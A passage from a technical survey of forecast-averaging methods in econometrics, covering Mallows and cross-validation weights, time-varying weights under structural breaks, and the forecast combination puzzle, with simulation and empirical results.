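The simulations used 50 observations and two models, a full regression and a forecast of zero. With a constant, seven useless predictors with $\rho=0.9$ and a horizon of four, leave-$h$-out averaging had the lowest MSFE whatever the size of the constant, beating the full regression, selection by either form of cross-validation, and leave-one-out averaging. When the data came from an autoregression with one lag, leave-$h$-out averaging was best at horizons of 4, 8 and 12, except for a strongly persistent series at horizon 4.

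Hansen also thought the distortion might not matter for long lists of autoregressions in large samples. The models compared there have $k$ and $k+1$ lags, where $k$ is large and the extra coefficient is tiny, and the ordinary count of coefficients is correct for such pairs.

### Optimality theorems for dependent data

*Model averaging by jackknife criterion in models with dependent data* (Zhang, Wan and Zou, 2013) extended Hansen and Racine's optimality theorem to regressions with correlated errors and to regressions with lagged outcomes. The result for correlated errors is surprising because correlation biases the leave-one-out criterion. *Time-varying model averaging* (Sun, Hong and colleagues, 2020) restates the conditions, which include normal errors and a largest model whose number of regressors grows more slowly than the lowest total risk $\xi_n$.

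The bias from correlation is at most proportional to the number of regressors, so under that condition it becomes negligible relative to the risk, which is why the theorem can hold. The largest model's estimation variance also becomes negligible relative to the risk, so this theorem, like the optimality theorem for the $\ln n$ penalty, gives little guidance on choosing between large and small nested models.

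Cheng, Ing and Yu, in *Toward optimal model averaging in regression models with time series errors*, change the fits as well as the criterion. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the errors, multiplying the data by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ makes the errors uncorrelated with variance one. Least squares on the transformed data is generalised least squares, and counting coefficients gives the right penalty again:

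$$(y-\hat\mu(w))'\Sigma^{-1}(y-\hat\mu(w))+2k(w).$$

Because $\Sigma$ is unknown, they estimate its inverse by fitting autoregressions to the residuals of a large preliminary regression. They prove that the resulting average is asymptotically optimal for nested models. The list of candidate models can be long enough to include the best single model, which the conditions of Wan and colleagues often rule out.

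In exchange, the average can use at most $N$ models, each with at least some minimum weight, and the shocks need bounded moments of order above $4N$, or above 20 for an average of up to five models. The errors must also be independent of the regressors, which excludes lagged outcomes. The loss in the theorem measures how well the average estimates the regression function $\mu$ after the transformation. When errors are autocorrelated, a forecaster would also want to predict the next error from past ones, but the loss does not measure how well this is done.

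Liao and Tsay (2020), in *Optimal Multistep VAR Forecast Averaging*, deal directly with lagged outcomes by averaging forecasts from vector autoregressions (VARs) with different numbers of lags. A VAR predicts several variables at once from the lags of all of them, so with three variables each extra lag adds nine coefficients. They scale the errors by the estimated error covariance matrix so that a volatile variable does not dominate the choice of weights.

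They prove that Mallows weights are asymptotically optimal for one-step forecasts, and that leave-$h$-out weights, computed separately for each horizon, are asymptotically optimal at longer horizons. The process must be a stationary VAR with independent shocks, and the maximum number of lags must grow more slowly than $n^{1/3}$. With a single variable, the one-step theorem comes close to Hansen's conjecture, but it concerns in-sample loss, while the conjecture was about the MSFE of the next value.

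Liao and Tsay's one-step theorem also requires the maximum number of lags to be negligible relative to the lowest total risk. The longest VAR alone would then be asymptotically optimal too and, as with the conditions of Wan and colleagues, the list of models would be too short to contain the best single VAR. Liao and Tsay call asymptotic optimality a weak property for one-step forecasts because AIC selection and several other methods share it.

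Their simulations are more useful for choosing a method. Direct forecasts use a separate regression for each horizon, while iterated forecasts predict the next quarter, treat that forecast as data, and repeat. Iterated forecasts with Mallows weights tended to be better when the candidate models included long enough lags and misspecification was mild. Direct forecasts with leave-$h$-out weights did substantially better when misspecification was severe, because iterating a wrong one-step model compounds its error. The advantage of direct forecasts shrank as the horizon and the maximum number of lags increased.

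Misspecified VARs cause a similar problem for Bayesian forecasters, who shrink the coefficients towards prior means and usually choose the amount of shrinkage by maximising the marginal likelihood. In *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs*, Schorfheide (2025) argues against using the marginal likelihood when the VAR may be wrong, and derives asymptotically unbiased estimates of multi-step forecast risk to replace it.

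### Many predictors and estimated factors

Economists often have a hundred or more predictors that move together. A factor-augmented regression replaces them with a few principal components, called factors, and adds lags of the outcome. The factors are estimates, and their estimation error can affect inference about the coefficients.

Cheng and Hansen showed that using estimated factors requires no correction when choosing weights. The estimated factors depend on the predictors but not on the outcome, so the original Mallows argument applies exactly when the models contain no lagged outcomes. For models with lagged outcomes, they proved that the Mallows and leave-$h$-out criteria are asymptotically unbiased for fixed weights, but they did not prove that the chosen weights are optimal.

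In their simulations, with 100 periods and 100 predictors, leave-$h$-out averaging had the lowest MSFE in nearly every setting, and Mallows averaging was usually second. At a horizon of 8 with strongly correlated errors, leave-$h$-out averaging had an MSFE about 3% below that of Mallows averaging, 7% below that of smoothed BIC and 10% below that of selection by BIC or cross-validation.

They then forecast 143 quarterly US series from 1960 to 2008, refitting the models and weights each quarter on the latest 100 quarters. The table gives the median across series of the root mean squared error, divided by that of a standard model with five factors.

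| Horizon | Leave-$h$-out weights | Leave-one-out weights | Mallows weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One quarter | 1.003 | 1.003 | 1.009 |
| Two quarters | 0.992 | 0.996 | 1.004 |
| Four quarters | 0.985 | 0.994 | 1.007 |

At four quarters, the methods rank as the theory predicts, but the differences are small. Leaving out the neighbours improves the median by less than 1%, and the best method beats a fixed five-factor model by 1.5%.

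### When the relationship changes

Most of the theory above assumes stationarity, but many economic series are not stationary. When a series has a stochastic trend, as a random walk does, its next value does not come from the same distribution as its past values, so the usual relationship between in-sample risk and MSFE no longer holds. *Multistep Forecast Averaging with Stochastic and Deterministic Trends* (2023) addresses such series.

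Relationships between variables can also change. Sun and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Stock and Watson that found substantial instability in 76 monthly US series, and a 2011 study by Rossi and Sekhposyan in which most models of output growth lost their predictive ability in the mid-1970s.

A regression with constant coefficients is misspecified if the true coefficients change over time, because it omits the interaction between the predictors and time. In a stationary series, a misspecified model's average error stays the same, so past errors are still a fair guide to future ones. This is no longer true after a structural break, which is an abrupt change in the coefficients. The Mallows, jackknife and leave-$h$-out criteria then estimate the average risk over the old and new regimes, but only the risk in the new regime matters for the next forecast.

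Suppose a predictor with variance 1 had a coefficient of 1 for 150 quarters and has had a coefficient of 0 for the last 50, with an error variance of 1 throughout. A regression on all 200 quarters gives a coefficient of about 0.75, and including the predictor reduces the sum of squared residuals by about 112. Mallows averaging therefore gives the constant-only model a weight of about 1%. Next quarter the combination has an excess squared error of about 0.55, while the constant-only model has almost none. Leave-one-out weights have the same problem, because three quarters of the errors used to choose them come from the period when the coefficient was 1.

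A forecaster could use only recent data, such as a window of the last 50 quarters. Estimating the coefficient would then add about 0.02 to the squared error. But if the break came 10 quarters ago, the same window would give a coefficient of about 0.8 and an excess error of about 0.66. If there was no break, cutting the sample from 200 quarters to 50 would raise the estimation noise of a 13-coefficient regression from about 0.07 per forecast to at least 0.26. A short window reduces bias but increases variance, and the best length depends on when the break occurred. No window helps with a break that happens after the last observation.

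The choice of window length may matter less in practice than this example suggests. In Cheng and Hansen's US forecasts four quarters ahead, leave-$h$-out averaging had a median relative error of 0.988 with a window of 75 quarters, 0.985 with 100 and 0.983 with 125.

### Weights that change over time

Sun and colleagues let both the coefficients and the weights change gradually. For each date $t$ they minimise a local version of the jackknife criterion,

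$$CV_t(w)=\sum_{s=1}^{n}K\Big(\frac{s-t}{nb}\Big)\big(y_s-\tilde y_s(w)\big)^2,\qquad K(u)=0.75(1-u^2)\ \text{ for } |u|\le1,$$

where $\tilde y_s(w)$ is the combined leave-one-out prediction. The function $K$ gives less weight to errors further from date $t$ and none to those more than $nb$ periods away. The same function weights the observations when fitting each model. The bandwidth $b$ thus does the job of a window length, but with a gradual cut-off.

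They prove that the weights for any given date attain the lowest possible local loss asymptotically. They assume that the coefficients change smoothly and that the lowest local risk grows without limit. The result covers lagged outcomes if the errors are independent. For correlated errors that are not normal, they assume that squared bias dominates the risk, which again limits what we can conclude from the theorem about choosing between large and small models. Estimation is hardest at the end of the sample, where forecasters need it, because the data lie on only one side of the date. The bias from changing coefficients shrinks there in proportion to the bandwidth instead of its square.

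Their experiments use the rule-of-thumb bandwidth $b=2.34\,n^{-0.2}$, which makes the estimates adapt slowly. With 200 quarters, the local window reaches back 162 quarters, and an observation from 81 quarters ago still gets 75% of the maximum weight. In the example with a break 50 quarters ago, the local estimate of the coefficient would be about 0.55 instead of 0.75. That reduces the excess squared error from about 0.56 to 0.30, but a plain 50-quarter window would do far better.

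The simulations used samples of 50 to 200 and changes that included gradual drift, cycles and a single break that doubled every coefficient. Time-varying weights usually had the lowest error. With the single break, they were best at every $R^2$ in samples larger than 50. Constant Mallows and jackknife weights were sometimes slightly better when the sample and $R^2$ were small. These comparisons measure the fit at every date in the sample. At most dates the method can use later observations as well as earlier ones, which makes the task easier than forecasting.

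For their test on real forecasts, Sun and colleagues used quarterly excess returns on the S&P 500 from 1947 to 2005, with fourteen predictors and fourteen nested regressions. They started the evaluation at thirteen different dates and always ended it in 2005. For four of those dates, the table gives the percentage reduction in squared forecast error relative to forecasting with the historical average return.

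| Evaluation starts | Time-varying jackknife | Constant jackknife | Mallows |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1967 | 17.7 | 17.6 | 16.6 |
| 1979 | 3.6 | −1.9 | −3.8 |
| 1991 | −22.4 | −21.9 | −23.5 |
| 2003 | 18.6 | 18.2 | 29.1 |

Time-varying weights beat constant jackknife weights for ten of the thirteen starting dates. They were the best of the seven methods for all seven dates up to 1985 and for none after that. The evaluation periods overlap heavily, so the thirteen results are far from independent, and the last period covers only twelve quarters.

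For the six starting dates from 1982 to 1997, all seven methods forecast worse than the historical average. The smallest candidate model included one predictor, so no choice of weights could have produced a forecast based on a constant alone.

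## Estimated weights against equal weights

Equal weights don't need to be estimated. A simple average of the models' forecasts is often as accurate as a combination using weights designed to be optimal, and sometimes more accurate. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, because the formulas for optimal weights could have produced equal weights but did not.

### The record of the simple average

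*Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed two decades of research and concluded that combining forecasts can improve accuracy substantially, and that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. Stock and Watson (2004) named the puzzle in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, which used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable over time and between countries, and on average they did worse than an autoregression. Combinations of these forecasts often beat the autoregression, and the most successful combinations, such as the mean, responded least to each forecast's recent performance.

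Most other comparisons found similar results. Timmermann, Genre and colleagues (2013) combined forecasts from the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, using weighting schemes such as past performance, least squares and Bayesian shrinkage. Few of the schemes beat the equal average for GDP growth or unemployment. *Forecast combination puzzle in the HAR model* reports large gains from simple averaging in forecasts of the Dow Jones index's volatility. Some older evidence favours estimated weights. In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1983), which shares its title with Bates and Granger's paper, Winkler and Makridakis tested five ways of estimating weights, and two of them beat the unweighted average.

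The puzzle persists in recent work. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization*, forecast each of five monthly US series using 119 regressions with one predictor each. They fitted each regression to ten years of data, estimated the weights over forty years and tested the combinations over the ten years to 2019. Unrestricted least-squares weights gave an MSFE 1.14 to 2.06 times that of the simple average, depending on the series and the horizon. Estimating so many weights could by itself cause much of this gap. With normally distributed forecasts and independent errors, fitting 119 weights to 480 months would raise the MSFE by about a third.

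The difference is much smaller with only two forecasts. *The Simulacrum* (2026) uses neural networks to imitate and combine two standard families of time-series models, ARIMA and exponential smoothing. On a public archive of time series, the network's combination beat an equal average of the two separate forecasts in about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the data set.

### How little equal weights can cost

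In the running example, the risk of giving the smaller model a weight of $w$ is

$$R(w)=8.67+12\left(w-\tfrac13\right)^2 .$$

Equal weights therefore have a total risk of 9.0, only 0.33 more than the oracle weights. With 100 observations, this difference is about 0.3% of the MSFE. The risk is so flat near its minimum that a moderately wrong weight raises it only slightly.

An estimated weight also differs from the oracle weight, and the difference varies from sample to sample. If this error were independent of the forecasts, the expected risk would be 8.67 plus 12 times the weight's mean squared error. Estimated weights would then beat equal weights only if their root mean squared error was below 1/6. Independence is a simplification, because the noise that distorts the fits also affects the weight.

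In this example, Mallows weights are too inaccurate to beat the simple average. Their root mean squared error is about 0.26 even when the error variance is known, and their total risk, which takes the dependence into account, is 9.6.

This result depends on the strength of the four extra regressors. The table leaves out the squared bias of 4 that both models share, so its figures are 4 lower than those above.

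| Signal in the added block | Oracle average | Equal weights | Mallows average |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 16 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 28.0 | 6.0 |

Equal weights do better than estimated weights when the two models are about equally good, which is also when the choice of weights matters least. They do worse when the added regressors are useless or clearly important. With fixed coefficients, the signal grows in proportion to the sample size, so a signal of 8 at 100 observations becomes 16 at 200, and the Mallows average becomes more accurate than equal weights. Equal weights lose a quarter of the signal at any sample size.

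### Error in the weights

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to error in estimating the weights from a finite sample. If the best weights are equal, the simple average already uses them, and estimation can only move the weights away from them. Estimation then raises the MSFE by about the average squared difference between the two combined forecasts. Smith and Wallis also re-examined a Stock and Watson study of forecasts around the 2001 US recession and judged that the simple average's advantage there had "no practical significance".

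Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, derive the cost of random weights more generally. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be two unbiased forecasts of a fixed quantity. If the estimated weight $\hat w$ is independent of them, the variance of the combination is

$$\mathrm{var}(y_c)=V(E\hat w)+\mathrm{var}(\hat w)\,\mathrm{var}(y_1-y_2),$$

where $V(E\hat w)$ is the variance with the weight fixed at its average value. The second term is the price of estimation. If the weight and the forecasts are correlated, the combination is also biased, by $\mathrm{cov}(\hat w,y_1-y_2)$, even though neither forecast is.

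Claeskens and colleagues simulated data from an autregression with two lags. One forecast uses only the latest value and the other only the value before it. They gave both forecasts their true coefficients and estimated only the weights, from 30 observations, in a million samples per setting. The table gives error variances for three settings. The last two columns use estimated weights, first inverse-variance weights and then weights from the Bates–Granger formula, which includes the covariance.

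| First forecast alone | Second forecast alone | Equal weights | Inverse variances | Covariance included |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| 2.78 | 1.69 | 1.77 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 5.26 | 2.32 | 2.71 | 2.32 | 2.28 |

When the forecasts are equally good, estimating the full formula raises the error variance by 3.5%. Almost all of this increase comes from the variability of the weight, and the squared bias is negligible in every setting. Inverse-variance weights avoid most of the increase, which supports Smith and Wallis's advice to ignore the covariances. But in the last row, the second forecast is so much better that both estimated rules beat equal weights by about 15%.

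The simulated process never changes, so estimation error in the weights is enough to produce the puzzle. But the size of the loss depends on the number of weights. It was 3.5% with one weight and 30 observations, while Lee and Lee found that MSFE doubled in their worst case, with 119 weights.

### Changing performance and the wrong target

Stock and Watson thought the success of the mean was hard to explain in a stationary environment. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) also notes that structural breaks probably contribute to the poor performance of estimated weights. In the earlier Bates–Granger example, with uncorrelated errors and variances of 1 and 2, the optimal weights give an error variance of 0.67, compared with 0.75 for equal weights. If the two forecasts then swap variances, the same weights give 1.0, while equal weights still give 0.75. The loss after a swap is three times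 the gain without one, so the weights must favour the better forecast more than three quarters of the time to beat equal weights on average. Such instability would explain why Stock and Watson's least responsive methods did best, even if past accuracy could be measured perfectly.

*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* adds that forecasts can be combined with either of two aims, and that a method designed for one may fail at the other. If one candidate is much better than the rest, the aim is to do as well as that candidate without knowing which it is. If the candidates contain different information, the aim is to beat them all.

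In the last row of the table above, inverse-variance weights do about as well as the better forecast, and no weights could do much better. With the two half-right models, equal weights are best, but smoothed AIC usually puts almost all the weight on one model. More data makes this worse, so the problem is not ordinary estimation error. The simple average sometimes wins because the formula it is compared with has the wrong target.

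### Fitting the models and the weights together

In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) attribute the puzzle to the usual practice of fitting the models first and then estimating the weights with those fits held fixed. They give one argument about statistical tests and another about accuracy.

Their first argument is that standard tests rarely detect differences between combinations of the same fitted models. In one simulation, the best weight on the first forecast was 0.25, so equal weights were clearly wrong. With fewer than 1,000 observations, half of them used for evaluation, the test rejected equal weights in fewer than half of the samples.

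In the running example, even someone who knew the oracle weight would need about 4,800 new forecasts, or 1,200 years of quarterly inflation, before the expected gain over equal weights was twice its standard error. Low power explains why so many studies find no significant difference between estimated and equal weights, but it cannot explain why estimated weights often have a higher measured error.

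The second argument is that, in large samples, estimating the coefficients and weights together gives a more accurate combination than estimating the weights in a second step, except where both approaches lead to the same forecast. Frazier and colleagues tested this on daily S&P 500 returns by combining the predictive distributions of two volatility models. The average log score (higher is better) was 3.348 with equal weights, 3.346 with weights estimated in a second step, and 3.360 with joint estimation. Joint estimation was significantly better than both alternatives, which did not differ significantly from each other.

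When the models are linear regressions, estimating their coefficients and weights jointly by least squares amounts to fitting a single regression on all the predictors. Many different weights give the same forecast because the coefficients can adjust freely. In their simulations of point forecasts, Frazier and colleagues combined a regression on the latest value with a regression on the value before it. Fitting the two jointly recovers the two-lag autoregression that generated the data, so it predictably beat every average of the two separately fitted models.

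For nested models, joint estimation always returns the largest model. In the running example, that model has a risk of 10, compared with 9.0 for equal weights. The large-sample theorem is correct, but it does not help a forecaster who is averaging because the sample is too small to estimate the full regression well. For that forecaster, error in the weights remains the better explanation of the puzzle.

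### Are Mallows and jackknife weights exempt?

Much of the evidence against estimated weights concerns weights obtained by regressing past outcomes on past forecasts. These regressions need a record of past forecasts, which is often short. When forecasts are made a year ahead, the latest errors are also missing because the outcomes are not yet known. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) presents a method that accounts for this delay. Mallows and jackknife weights can be computed without a record of past forecasts.

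Mallows weights save the forecaster from setting aside a second sample, but the weight is still hard to estimate. In the running example, a regression on 100 past forecasts would estimate the weight with a standard error of about 0.29, and reducing that to 1/6 would take about 300 past forecasts. Mallows weights, computed from the same 100 observations used to fit the models, have a root mean squared error of 0.26. Zou and colleagues write both problems as minimising the same kind of quadratic function of the weights, built from the cross-products of the candidate forecasts. When those forecasts are very similar, either criterion is flat in some directions, and noise can change the weights a lot.

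Equal weights did much worse than Mallows averaging in Hansen's 2008 simulations, but the nested lists of models in those simulations included some that were much too small. A list of models with similar accuracy would be a harder test for Mallows averaging.

Liu and Kuo made a more direct comparison using US stock returns. They forecast the quarterly equity premium, the return on the S&P 500 minus the Treasury bill rate, from 1965 to 2011. They fitted a model for every subset of ten predictors, and each quarter they refitted the models and weights on all the data from 1947 up to that point. The benchmark was the historical average premium, which had been difficult to beat consistently with single-predictor regressions.

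Mallows and jackknife averaging both had lower cumulative squared error than the benchmark, and jackknife had the lower of the two. Smoothed AIC and smoothed BIC were ahead of the benchmark until 1997 but not afterwards. Liu and Kuo's own weights, which minimise an estimate of the combination's risk, performed best among the estimated weights. One version reduced squared error by 2.23% relative to the historical average, with a p-value of 0.025. Another version performed similarly and is equivalent to Liu and Okui's heteroskedasticity-robust Mallows averaging.

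Liu and Kuo also tried equal weights, averaging all the regressions of each size from one to ten predictors. The averages of the four-predictor and five-predictor regressions did about as well as their estimated weights, and the other eight did worse. A forecaster in 1965 would not have known which size to choose, so this comparison gives equal weights some benefit of hindsight. But an equal average over all the subsets would probably have done well without any choice of size, because it would include each predictor in half of the models, as the five-predictor average does.

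These results suggest that good model-averaging weights can match a well-chosen simple average on real data, but not that they clearly beat it. The gain over the benchmark is small, and the evidence comes from a single series of 188 quarterly returns. In Liu and Kuo's simulations, the best size for the equal-weighted regressions increased with the $R^2$, while estimated weights adapted to it. Estimating weights is therefore most justified when the forecaster has little idea how many predictors matter.

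### One very bad candidate

Unlike equal weights, estimated weights can fall to zero when a model is very poor. Suppose the forecaster in the running example adds a regression on a constant alone, which omits the smaller model's predictor, and that this predictor has a signal of 100. With equal weights, each of the three models gets a third, and the total risk rises from 9.0 to 20.6 because the forecast misses a third of the strong predictor's contribution. The oracle weights put almost no weight on the new model, so their risk stays at about 8.7. The risk of the Mallows average stays at about 9.6.

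The damage one biased model does to an equally weighted forecast depends on the number of models. With $M$ models, a bias that only one of them has adds $1/M^2$ of its square to the combined squared error. That is a ninth with three models but less than a ten-thousandth with Lee and Lee's 119 forecasts. The simple average therefore works well for long lists of similar forecasts, such as those from single predictors or a survey of professionals, but not for short lists that mix sensible models with very crude or very large ones. In Hansen and Racine's wage data, for example, the simple average would have given an eleventh of the weight to a regression with 64 coefficients fitted to only 100 people.

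Forecasters can remove poor models before averaging the rest equally. Removing a model gives it a weight of zero, so this still uses the data to choose weights, and the choice of models to drop is subject to the same noise as any other selection. A simple average that looks free of estimation error may owe part of its success to earlier screening.

### Shrinking towards equal weights

A compromise is to move the estimated weights part of the way towards equality:

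$$w_m(\alpha)=\alpha\hat w_m+\frac{1-\alpha}{M},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1 .$$

At $\alpha=0$ this is the simple average, and at $\alpha=1$ it leaves the estimated weights unchanged. Because squared error is convex in the weights, the loss at $\alpha=1/2$ is at most the average of the losses at $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$.

It often does better than that. In the two-model table, halfway weights have a risk of 5.1 at a signal of 8, almost as low as that of equal weights. At a signal of 16 their risk is 6.0, the same as for Mallows averaging, but at a signal of 100 it is 11.5, nearly twice that of Mallows averaging. A fixed compromise reduces the loss from a bad equal average but doesn't eliminate it, so the amount of shrinkage should depend on the data.

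Diebold and Pauly proposed a Bayesian version in 1990. In 2019 Diebold and Shin introduced the "egalitarian lasso", which penalises the distance of each weight from $1/M$. Lee and Lee use a closely related approach. Write $\bar f$ for the simple average and $f_m$ for forecast $m$. With weights that sum to one, the error of the simple average can be written as

$$y-\bar f=\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m(f_m-\bar f)+u,$$

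where $u$ is the error of the new combination. The forecaster can therefore look for departures from the average that help to predict the average's own mistakes.

One of their methods, boosting, starts from the simple average. At each step it adds to the forecast a very small amount of the departure that most reduces squared error. Stopping after a limited number of steps keeps the combination close to the simple average. The table gives boosting's MSFE divided by that of the simple average.

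| Series | One month ahead | Two months ahead | Three months ahead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real personal income | 0.961 | 1.014 | 1.000 |
| Consumer price index | 0.883 | 0.929 | 1.005 |
| Consumption price index | 0.866 | 0.932 | 1.014 |
| Industrial production | 0.985 | 1.086 | 0.961 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.877 | 0.877 | 0.948 |

The gains reach 13% one month ahead but mostly disappear at three months. Boosting on the original forecasts, following Diebold and Shin's approach, beat the simple average in 14 of the 15 cases, but by at most 7%. Both results are much better than those from unrestricted least squares on the same forecasts, so the data did contain information about the weights.

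Some caution is necessary because Lee and Lee tried many variants, and some did worse than the simple average. A forecaster choosing a variant in advance could not count on picking the best one. The simple average was also a fairly weak benchmark for unemployment, where an autoregression with one lag beat it by 4% to 5%.

*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* suggests another use for the simple average, as an additional candidate when weighting the forecasts. This can help methods that score each forecast separately. It doesn't change the Mallows or jackknife combination, because their permitted weights already include the simple average and their criteria would give it the same value as before. To favour equal weights, these methods need an explicit penalty or a shrinkage factor such as $\alpha$. Estimating $\alpha$ is about as hard as estimating the weight itself when there are two models,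 but with thirteen inflation regressions it replaces twelve free weights with one number, which is likely to be easier to estimate from 200 quarters of data.
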